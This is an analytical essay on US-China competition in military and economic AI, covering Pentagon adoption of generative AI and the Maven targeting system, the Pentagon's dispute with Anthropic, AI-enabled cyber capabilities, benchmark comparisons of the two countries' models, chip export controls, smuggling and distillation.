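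The orders that apply to everyone may matter more than the projects. AI suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the department within 30 days of public release. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office have seven days to justify the refusal. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive internal rules. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what its developers and users intend.

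Judging by these orders, Hegseth seems to accept Ding's diagnosis but not his timetable. Nearly all the orders aim to reduce organisational delay caused by inaccessible data, slow approvals and old contracts. But the board can't waive laws, and Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Congress put its own binding requirements into the 2026 defence act.

The clearest success so far is GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Only 80,000 people were using AI there at first, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, blamed confusion about where to find the tool and what the rules allowed. By June it had 1.5 million users. Fortune (2026) reports that the department counted 1.7 million users, out of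 a workforce of about 3 million, when it announced military versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August.

That is a nearly 19-fold increase in six months, far faster than electricity ever spread. DefenseScoop (2026) adds that the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force have all adopted the platform as their preferred system. But the user count includes people who tried the chatbot once as well as those who rely on it daily. Much of the work is also paperwork such as contracts, and doing it faster helps a military but probably doesn't add much to its fighting power.

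### Generative AI in the Iran war

The military uses AI for targeting as well as paperwork, through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. In 2024, one command was feeding it 179 data sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. An operator picks one and compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator then orders the attack and watches the result. People used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

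The military gains seem large. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment of 2023 and 2024 exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before. CSIS based part of its account on unpublished documents from Palantir, which has an interest in favorable comparisons.

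Most of that isn't generative AI. Maven's image recognition is older than any large language model. Anthropic's Claude provided the language layer, which lets operators ask questions in plain English, summarises documents and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery told Katrina Manson, for her book on Maven, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition. That figure doesn't show how much of the speed in Iran came from Claude.

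Journalists disagree somewhat about what Claude did there. The Decoder, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates other parts of Maven and doesn't recommend targets. Both accounts can be right, because the first covers the whole system. The military's rules still require a person to select every target.

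Faster targeting makes an army stronger only if its information is good. A Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. The building had once belonged to a neighboring military base, and a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, but American intelligence apparently never updated its records. Defense One concludes that Maven let planners move faster than they could check their data. The old record could have misled a slow planner too, but someone with days for each target has more chances to notice a school.

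Even perfect targeting may add less to national power than one would expect from the numbers. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, quoted in Defense One, describes this style of war as "operational excellence" that lacks an explanation of how hitting the targets would achieve the war's aims.

Maven partly supports both sides of the argument about speed. The Pentagon started the project in 2017, Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir spent years connecting data sources and training users, which is the slow organisational work that Ding describes. But the military was using Claude in a major war about 15 months after Palantir announced, in November 2024, that it would bring the model to classified networks. Once an army has built the connections, it can add a new model quickly, but an army without such a system would have to do the slow work first.

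The Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. The money is meant to help link sensors and commanders across all the services, an effort that has moved more slowly. In April 2025 government auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide it and wasn't tracking progress towards concrete goals.

### The fight with Anthropic

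Hegseth's January memo also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic had signed a contract in July 2025 that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company three days to drop those limits. Anthropic refused on February 26, two days before the war with Iran began.

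Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label never before applied over a dispute like this one, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that quotes the later court opinion, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. American forces were using Claude in combat at the time.

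The courts have split over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic, which he made under different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation. Anthropic says AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

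Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case, and the request was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

The dispute matters for competition with China because it shows that a military may not be using its country's best model. Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks that Maven uses. Michael complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't simply switch on others, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply those networks. But if replacing one supplier takes about six months, the 30-day rule for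 new models is still mostly a goal.

Both sides have a reasonable complaint. A military can't plan around a supplier that might object to a mission, but a supplier has good reason to object if it thinks its product will kill the wrong people. Whichever side is right, the dispute weakens American power, because it removes one of the country's strongest developers from military work and shows other developers what they could lose by disagreeing. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business.

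### What the Chinese military is doing

China's military doctrine calls for "intelligentization", which means building AI into weapons, command and logistics. Chinese strategists present it as the stage after mechanisation (engines and armour) and "informatization" (networked computers). Anthropic says the strategists see it as the way to match and eventually surpass the American military.

Most of the public evidence about generative AI comes from procurement notices, in which military units announce what they want to buy and who won the contract. Anthropic says the army wants DeepSeek's models for offensive cyber work as well as drone swarms. Anthropic wants tighter controls on Chinese labs, so it has a reason to make military use sound advanced. The general claim is still plausible, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a Chinese unit can run the model on its own computers without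 permission.

Chinese officers therefore avoid some of the trouble that Hegseth had. A supplier cannot cut off their access to an open-weight model in the middle of an operation, and they can install it on a secret network without first signing a contract. They still have to connect the model to sensors, radios and weapons, which took Palantir years.

A purchase is also a long way from a working weapon. The two countries look most alike at the purchasing stage.

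| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Contracts with several frontier developers; 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil | DeepSeek models for unmanned vehicles and cyber operations, according to Anthropic |
| Trial | Seven projects under Hegseth's strategy; exercises with Maven since at least 2023 | Little public evidence of how well the systems perform |
| Use in combat | Claude, as part of Maven, in the war with Iran | None: China has not fought a major war since 1979 |

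Hegseth counts the experience in the last row as a major American asset. He wrote in January that two decades of operations had produced combat data "that no other military can replicate". That data may be less useful in a war over Taiwan, because most of it comes from fighting enemies without modern navies or air forces.

Ding doubts that China is better than the United States at turning civilian technology into military strength, although many Americans assume it is. In a forthcoming paper he compares how well the two countries share technology, facilities and people between industry and the armed forces, and he finds China well behind. He and Dafoe write that the Chinese military tends to look for "trump card" weapons that could cancel out American strengths. If electricity is a good guide to AI, that search is a mistake, because AI will matter more in communications, intelligence and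 logistics. But a single weapon that worked against aircraft carriers would still matter a lot in a war near China's coast.

### Cyber operations, where weeks may be enough

Anthropic's claim about speed is most convincing for hacking. A tool that finds a flaw in a program needs no new aircraft or factory. The attack it produces is also software, which a small team can test on a copy of the target and then send over a network. Spy agencies already have such teams. AI for hacking is therefore more like the submarine than like electricity, because it has one use and a few specialists can adopt it without much reorganisation.

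Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before others attacked it. The model's ability to chain flaws together matters because one flaw often gives an attacker only partial access, perhaps to a web browser, and a second can extend that access to the computer running it. Finding combinations that work used to take experts a lot of time.

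Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, made a record number of fixes in April, almost 20 times as many as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

Ding calls Mythos a wake-up call, but he notes that Mozilla's own account also showed that many of its systems were already fairly well protected. He isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. A defender can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it.

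The weak point in cyber defence is installing repairs. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers, but a water company may run control software that nobody has updated for ten years, because updating it means shutting down the pumps. Attackers can use a new model straight away, while defenders have to get repairs into thousands of separate organisations. Slow diffusion, which is comforting in Ding's account of armies, is therefore dangerous in cybersecurity. For a while after each jump in AI ability, the country with the most old, connected equipment may be the most exposed, even if it also has the best model.

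The public knows much less about Chinese models. Beijing's plan to ban exports of AI that writes malicious code suggests that officials think Chinese developers have such systems or soon will, but it doesn't show how close any Chinese model is to matching Mythos Preview.

If a Chinese lab builds an equivalent, its government might see the results first. Anthropic warns of this, and Ding thinks the warning has some validity. Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities could require a lab to report the flaws its model finds to the state. But the rules don't make clear who counts as a provider or how serious a flaw must be to be reported, and Ding cites a study that casts doubt on whether the responsible ministry could handle all the reports it seems to demand. A model that finds thousands of flaws would make it even harder for the ministry to keep up.

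Breaking into a system is also only the first step. Stolen documents can be useful immediately, but to switch off a port during a crisis, spies must get in early, stay hidden and hope that nobody replaces the system before they need it. A new model can greatly speed up the break-in without shortening the wait between the break-in and the crisis.

The delays in these cases differ greatly, but they are measured to different endpoints, so the comparison is only rough.

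| Technology | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in American factories | main inventions, around 1880 | take-off in the 1920s | about 40 years |
| Radio in the US Navy | 1899 | full adoption | 15 years |
| Submarines | first modern boat, 1900 | substantial fleets in all leading navies, 1913 | 13 years |
| Maven | start of the project, 2017 | more than 1,000 targets in a day, 2026 | 9 years |
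| Claude on classified networks | partnership with Palantir, November 2024 | war with Iran, February 2026 | 15 months |
| GenAI.mil | opening, December 2025 | 1.5 million users, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Mythos Preview at Mozilla | release to partners, April 2026 | record month of repairs, April 2026 | under a month |

The quick cases all involved adding a model to a system that already worked: Palantir's platform, the Pentagon's networks or Mozilla's system for repairing bugs. Ding's theory is about building such systems. Anthropic's timeline of "weeks" is therefore plausible for a capability that fits into an existing system, but much less plausible for one that needs a new kind of unit or weapon. For example, an army could get faster targeting this year and still need a decade to work out how to fight with thousands of drones.

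### Which economy is adopting AI faster?

Adoption of AI across the economy probably matters more than any of this in a long contest. Ding and Dafoe cite a study of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 that found that more productive economies tended to have more effective armies. Anthropic's darker scenario for 2028 also depends on adoption.

Ding thinks China has a "diffusion deficit". It has strong cloud companies, especially Alibaba, but Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing. Cloud use matters for AI because most companies reach large models over the internet, and because a firm that has moved its records to the cloud has usually put them in a form that AI agents can read. The gap may overstate China's problem, however, since a factory can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on its own machines.

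China, however, has installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in recent years, many times the American number, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Most of these machines weld, lift or paint in fixed patterns and contain no generative AI. But the factories that own them also have the technicians, sensors and maintenance contracts that smarter robots would need. By Ding's own reasoning about skills and complementary investments, this should give China a head start if AI moves from offices into factories.

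The share of firms that use AI is a poor basis for comparison because it counts a law firm whose partners occasionally ask a chatbot for a summary the same as a warehouse that has rebuilt its whole operation around agents. Governments also have reasons to want a high number. Beijing's aim of 70 percent adoption of agents and AI-enabled devices by 2027 gives local officials a target to report against, much as Hegseth's order to measure usage does for American commanders. Output per worker would be harder to inflate, but the history of computers suggests it could take years to rise. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

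For now, America leads in cloud use and China in robots, so AI should strengthen them in different ways. America's software economy should gain first from agents that write code, analyse intelligence or run a bank's back office. China's automated manufacturers should gain more from AI that can make missiles, ships and drones in large numbers. Those gains will probably come later because the machines have to be built first, but in a long war they could be worth more than the gains from software.

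## How large is the American lead, and do export controls preserve it?

America's advantage in software depends partly on having better AI models than China, but estimates of that lead range from a few weeks to most of a year. Estimates can vary that much even for a single model. Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put it about a month and a half behind the best American models on one popular index and about five months behind on another. A week later, British and American government testers reported that it was far behind the leading American models at hacking.

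### Different tests, different gaps

The estimate of a month and a half uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into a score out of 100. American models had reached Kimi K3's score 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier. Fitting smooth trend lines to all the releases gives a gap of 2.9 months. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the index, and developers can train models specifically for both, so scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability.

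The five-month estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so a high score on a hard test counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Using data through December 2025, Epoch found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In a later comparison, Epoch found that the best open-weight models, led by Chinese ones, had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla also estimates a four-month gap for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

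The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, has reported larger gaps. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had placed it alongside American models only two months old. Part of the difference comes from tests the public can't see. One of these is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a working program in another programming language and hidden checks test the new version. DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

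Although CAISI is part of a government that wants America to be ahead, it chose its tests before it saw the results and checked that its copy of DeepSeek V4 could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also reported a smaller gap two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

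Hacking tests show the widest differences. UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best American models turned an average of 20 of these into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 managed none. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, which includes credit for partial progress, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

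Kimi K3 was still dangerous, and Moonshot was about to publish its weights. The testers also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders and the testers had built a way in.

The smallest estimates of the American lead are given as percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. The index uses chess-style ratings from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The top models were rated around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage itself means little, because the scale has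 no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without making the models any more alike.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at a record-low 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent for most of the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent, which it called the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). China Daily must have used a different measure from Stanford's, on which the gap was already smaller in April.

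| Estimate | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | best at each time | 7 months on average |
| Stanford, April 2026 | best on Arena | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | best at the time | 6 percent |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
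| scaling01, July 2026, Epoch index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

### How three points can hide eight months

CAISI's method explains why a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. It borrows from the statistics of school exams, treating each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100 percent as ability rises.

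CAISI then converts ability into a rating on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. How much this changes the success rate depends on the task:

| DeepSeek V4's chance | GPT-5.5's chance with 14 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 97% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |

A test made up mostly of easy tasks will therefore show a near tie. Real results are messier than the formula but follow the same pattern. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, while on PortBench the difference was 34 points. Averaging many nearly solved tests therefore makes it look as if China has almost caught up.

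Gaps in months usually measure how long ago America was where China is now, but China may take longer than that to reach America's current level. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between December 2026 and March 2027. That would be a delay of roughly 9 to 11 months, about twice the backward-looking gap.

Epoch AI's figures also fit together poorly. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on its index, and it finds that the frontier gains 14 points a year, so that gap should equal about seven months, not four. Companies release models at irregular intervals and each score has a wide margin of error, so a change of a month or two in any of these estimates probably isn't meaningful.

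### Models that nobody outside can test

These comparisons mostly date models from their release, but developers finish them earlier and use them privately. Anthropic's staff gained access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. CAISI's eight-month figure covers only publicly released models, so it excludes Mythos Preview.

American companies were probably holding back more than Chinese ones in the summer of 2026. scaling01 thinks OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their best models because of legal uncertainty over systems that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. American labs also do more safety testing before release, which could add about a month to their true lead. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the July estimates are somewhat out of date. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed,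 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, which public tests can't detect, though an intelligence agency perhaps could. The gap measured by public tests is therefore best treated as a rough minimum, and it is least informative about the models that would matter most to a military.

### The gap in compute

America's lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models. According to an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

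The unit in that analysis is "total processing performance", or TPP, which the American chip rules also use. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. TPP doesn't measure memory, the speed of the links between chips, or how easy the chip is for programmers to use.

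The forecast assumes that both companies can carry out their plans. Huawei's plans depend on SMIC making enough working chips with older equipment, and on a supply of fast memory that China can't yet make at scale. Huawei's output could grow even as its share falls from 4 to 2 percent. If Nvidia triples its output in 2027, the forecast share implies that Huawei's would rise by half.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out other suppliers in both countries. Chan told Congress that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned to make 500,000 of its own. Google's and Amazon's chips add to the American total. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into one system, which uses more power. The extra power use is less of a handicap in China than in America, because China has spare electricity.

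China's chip output doesn't measure its companies' computing power, because many of them use Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary that argues for tighter controls. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic cites a study forecasting that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, so the figure doesn't measure the current lead.

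American companies' higher spending would leave a large gap even without export controls. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned in the spring to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba's plan comes to less than $18 billion a year.

### Which chips the rules cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces American export controls. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and until late 2025 BIS normally presumed it would refuse. The first version of this rule covered chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but had slower links.

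In October 2023 BIS stopped considering link speed and applied its strictest controls to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also added a measure of performance per square millimetre of silicon, to stop companies from getting around the rule by selling many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just below 2,400. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but can move data in and out of memory faster. That makes it weak for training but quite good at running finished models, where memory speed is often the limit. Because the threshold was based on processing power, it allowed a chip that was better for some purposes than the banned H100.

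In January 2025 the departing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, the rule would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 Trump's officials said they wouldn't enforce it.

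### What Trump loosened and tightened

Trump has since tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 his administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. That summer he allowed sales again, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security began judging applications for such chips case by case. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, so Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still don't qualify.

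By November 2026 officials had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers that included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*. The Pentagon lists all four as linked to the Chinese military. If all the approved chips were H200s, which match the H100 in TPP, and all of them arrived, they would add more computing power than smugglers had brought in through 2025. But approved chips may not be delivered, and Beijing has made its companies ask permission before they buy. The vetting also seems to have been poor. The same commentary cites a *New York Times* report that Commerce cleared sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company whose registered address was empty.

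In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again, this time for rented chips. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Unusually, BIS also said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that Commerce officials were reluctant to take responsibility for it.

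According to Morrison Foerster, a company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s. Frontier training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so no data centre below the limit could host one for a Chinese lab.

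Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among buildings they run as one system, but a Chinese lab could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated operators. That would be a bad way to train a large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for serving customers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Officials fear that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on. American-owned buyers there can get an exemption. Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

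### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a country where the sale is legal and then move them to China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Servers are fairly easy to hide in ordinary trade, and the American seller may deal only with the first buyer.

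In a larger case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments of Nvidia hardware. The US Justice Department is running a criminal investigation into whether the chips ended up in China. In November 2026, Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his ties to Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. American officials reportedly suspected a Chinese intelligence effort aimed at him. The board reinstated him 11 days later after hearing from senior people in the government, and Trump said he had felt strongly that Jensen Huang should return.

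Jensen Huang told Congress on December 1 that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. In his prepared remarks, he said he hadn't believed Alice Huang was a Chinese spy and didn't think he had ever given her confidential information. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* first states as fact that $10 billion in restricted chips reached Chinese companies and the military, but later says investigators are still trying to establish where Megaspeed's chips went.

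Megaspeed's business makes it hard to judge from outside whether the company broke export controls. A cloud company could put Nvidia chips in a Southeast Asian data centre and rent them to Chinese customers, and until November 2026 American officials generally treated such rentals as outside the controls. Moving the same chips to China without a licence would be a crime. The sales figures look the same in both cases, so investigators need to find out where the chips are.

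Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is uncertain because researchers have to infer the number from indirect evidence. Still, the charges against Supermicro's co-founder alone involve billions of dollars of hardware, so smuggling clearly went beyond small shipments.

### Renting chips abroad

Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres on American chips that they couldn't legally import, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. If that estimate and Epoch's estimate for smuggled chips are shares of similar totals, smuggled and rented chips together would make up more than half of Chinese companies' compute, but Epoch's total might leave out chips abroad.

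The November rule controls shipments of chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, but only if the shipper knows about those customers. It doesn't forbid the companies to rent the chips. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let Commerce license the rental itself, but the Senate hasn't passed it. Critics of the November rule also want cloud companies to be required to verify their customers' identities, as banks are. Without that requirement, a Chinese lab could rent through a front company without the chip seller knowing.

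BIS also suggests that some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were illegal. Morrison Foerster, which advises technology companies, calls this contestable. The dispute could matter a good deal to operators that signed long contracts when most people in the industry thought renting was allowed.

### How much do Chinese labs owe to distillation?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

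DeepSeek, the lab that most worries Washington, accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges, about 1 percent. That is far too few to have given a model most of its knowledge. But a lab can also use distillation to teach its model one particular skill, such as working through a long programming task, with as few as 1,000 of a better model's answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore be valuable if they were well chosen.

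Outsiders can't check how Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs. Anthropic can't see what the labs did with the answers, and they may have used some for testing or ordinary product work. Anthropic also competes with these labs. Its call for a law against "distillation attacks" suggests that current law doesn't settle whether they are illegal.

Some people in China agree with Anthropic that the country's labs rely on distillation. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation as the "back door" on which the labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that saved labs from building their own supply of training data. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of Chinese progress and points to original work, such as ways to handle very long texts with much less computing.

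On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation is one possible reason, according to scaling01. Others are that catching up is easier than leading, that labs can train models on the skills the index measures, and that the faster pace may partly reflect luck or the choice of the two fastest Chinese labs for the comparison. The larger gaps on CAISI's private tests are consistent with both distillation and training for public tests. Neither set of results shows how far behind the Chinese labs would be if they had not trained on Claude's answers.

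### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls can cite Chinese executives. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The executive also dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

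Executives sometimes exaggerate shortages to excuse a weak model or get more help from the state, so their companies' spending is better evidence. Chinese companies have rented data centres in other countries and bought chips through smugglers, which they would have little reason to do if Huawei could supply all they needed. The evidence shows that Chinese labs want more compute than they can get, and that the controls are one reason for the shortage.

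It is much harder to show that the controls caused the American lead in models. American companies have far more money and were ahead before October 2022. Since then, the gap has fluctuated without a clear trend. If Epoch and the Institute for Progress are roughly right, the controls have also leaked so badly that the gap can't show what strict controls would do. Anthropic concludes from this that closing the loopholes would produce a much longer lead, as in its hopeful scenario for 2028. That prediction is reasonable, but Chinese labs found ways around the earlier rules and might do so again.

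Nvidia, David Sacks and Jeffrey Ding all warn, for different reasons, that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but Chan reaches a similar conclusion without having that stake. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry later, because labs that once wrote software for Nvidia chips now work with Huawei and Cambricon to improve Chinese hardware.

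Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers have still made little progress on the hardest parts. It is right about the dates, but American policy changed the behaviour of at least one company. Huawei used to have TSMC make its chips, and took the lead in organising a network of Chinese factories and equipment makers only after Washington stopped TSMC from doing so.

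Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market grew to 41 percent in 2025, but companies can gain share without improving their products when a government removes the leading seller. Output is a better measure of their progress. According to Chan, Chinese factories aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a year to 100,000 within one or two years. SMIC is testing a Chinese-made version of the older lithography machines it now imports, and a Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though its commercial use is probably years away.

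Anthropic and Chan could both be right about chips. Chinese production could grow fivefold while Nvidia's grows faster, which would leave China further behind in total compute but much less vulnerable to American pressure. Whether that is a good result for Washington depends, as Ding argues, on how soon AI changes national power.

Sacks's alternative, selling to China to keep it dependent on American chips, is now getting a partial test. If Alibaba and Tencent take large deliveries of H200s and cut their orders from Huawei, he will have a good case. If they buy H200s without cutting those orders, the sales will have added to China's compute without slowing its chip industry. The executive whom Anthropic quotes expected that imports would not slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. That prediction supports selling only if America doesn't mind strengthening Chinese AI in the meantime.

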